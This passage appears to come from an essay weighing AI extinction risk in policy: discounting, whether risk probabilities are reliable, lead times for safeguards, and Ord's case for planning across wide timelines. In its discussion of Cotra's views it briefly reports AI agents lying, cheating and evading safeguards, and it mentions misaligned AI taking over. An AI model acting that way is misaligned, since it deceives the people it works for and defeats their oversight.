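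|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 years | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 years | 8.2% | 22% |
| 100 years | 13.5% | 96% |
| 200 years | 37% | Over 100% |

The people who put p at 20% and 50% would both still act against a harm expected within a decade, whichever discount rate they used. At 3% a year, only the one who says 50% would act against a harm 50 years away, and neither would act against one 100 years away. Discounting therefore makes very little difference if AI displaces humans in 2032, but a great deal if it does so in 2450, the median date the sceptics gave in 2023.

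A short planning horizon has a more abrupt effect. A minister who counts only what happens before the next election gives no weight to a disaster one year after it. The minister could accept every forecast in the first table in the previous subsection and still not start the agency, because all its benefits come in a later term.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, so the weight a person gives those generations affects L even if the catastrophe happens next year. But someone who gives them no weight would still count eight billion deaths. Suppose that AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a two-year pause would lead to 20 million more deaths. If only people alive today count, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who also values future generations would accept a smaller reduction.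 These two people would disagree about the pause only if they expected it to lower the chance by less than 0.25 points.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

All of this arithmetic needs probabilities, and some critics think nobody has usable ones. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". That claim has some support, since people's answers depend heavily on the format of the question and nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what self-improving AI would lead to.

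Others object to the surveys that produce the numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked how much people should worry, when the useful work was to analyse particular risks and set policy for them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also criticises how the 2023 survey framed its questions. O’Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represented the field.

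An unreliable probability can still be enough for some decisions. If p could be anywhere between 1% and 40%, a safeguard with a threshold of 0.5% is worthwhile and one with a threshold of 60% isn't. The uncertainty matters for policies in between, which may well include a pause. A government that doesn't adopt one of these policies is also guessing, because it assumes the risk is below the threshold. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments need better grounds for restricting people than for leaving them alone.

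Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's article than most people who are as worried about extinction as she is. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Such rules make science slow, but they let people with different starting assumptions agree on what the evidence has established. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she suspects that governments that relied less on science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

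She worries that agreement may come too late. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach a consensus. AI changes much faster than that. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual work without AI.

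Waiting for consensus adds to the lead time. If scientists need ten years to agree and governments then need five to build a safeguard, the lead time is 15 years. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. On his forecast, it would probably arrive before the safeguard. On a forecast of 2090, there would be plenty of time, so part of the dispute over evidence is a dispute about dates.

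Cotra thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could still form in time. Researchers have already seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, and faster AI progress also produces evidence faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly predicts that the beliefs of American and Chinese experts will converge as the risks become more apparent, though it expects that a survey of them today would find no clear majority on the risks or the remedies. Whether their beliefs converge early enough depends on whether there will be a warning.

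### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that we should stop choosing between short and long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to 100 years. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to after 2050, although people think of him as a leading advocate of short timelines.

Two people whose forecasts cover the same wide range of dates can sound as if they disagree. One warns that AI could transform the world within three years, focusing on that possibility because it is the most urgent, and the other points out that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord notes that both can be right. A journalist who asked each for a single year would probably report a disagreement about dates.

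Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear. By then, only crude emergency measures will be possible. Ord recommends that governments put more effort into preparing for advanced AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

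But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. Training students, doing basic research and founding new fields take years to produce results, but may achieve far more than quick projects. Ord once thought there was too little time left to write another book. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is an 80% chance transformative AI will not arrive before then. Long-term plans also have to work in a changed world. By 2035, different companies may be leading, China may be ahead in chips, and the public may be angry about unemployment.

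The case for a wide range of dates is weaker for someone with good evidence that others lack, such as a researcher who can measure how much AI is speeding up a company's work. Even two funders who accept Ord's forecast could divide their budgets differently. One might spend most of its money on emergency plans for 2028 because few other people are making them, while the other trains researchers who will be useful in 2040.
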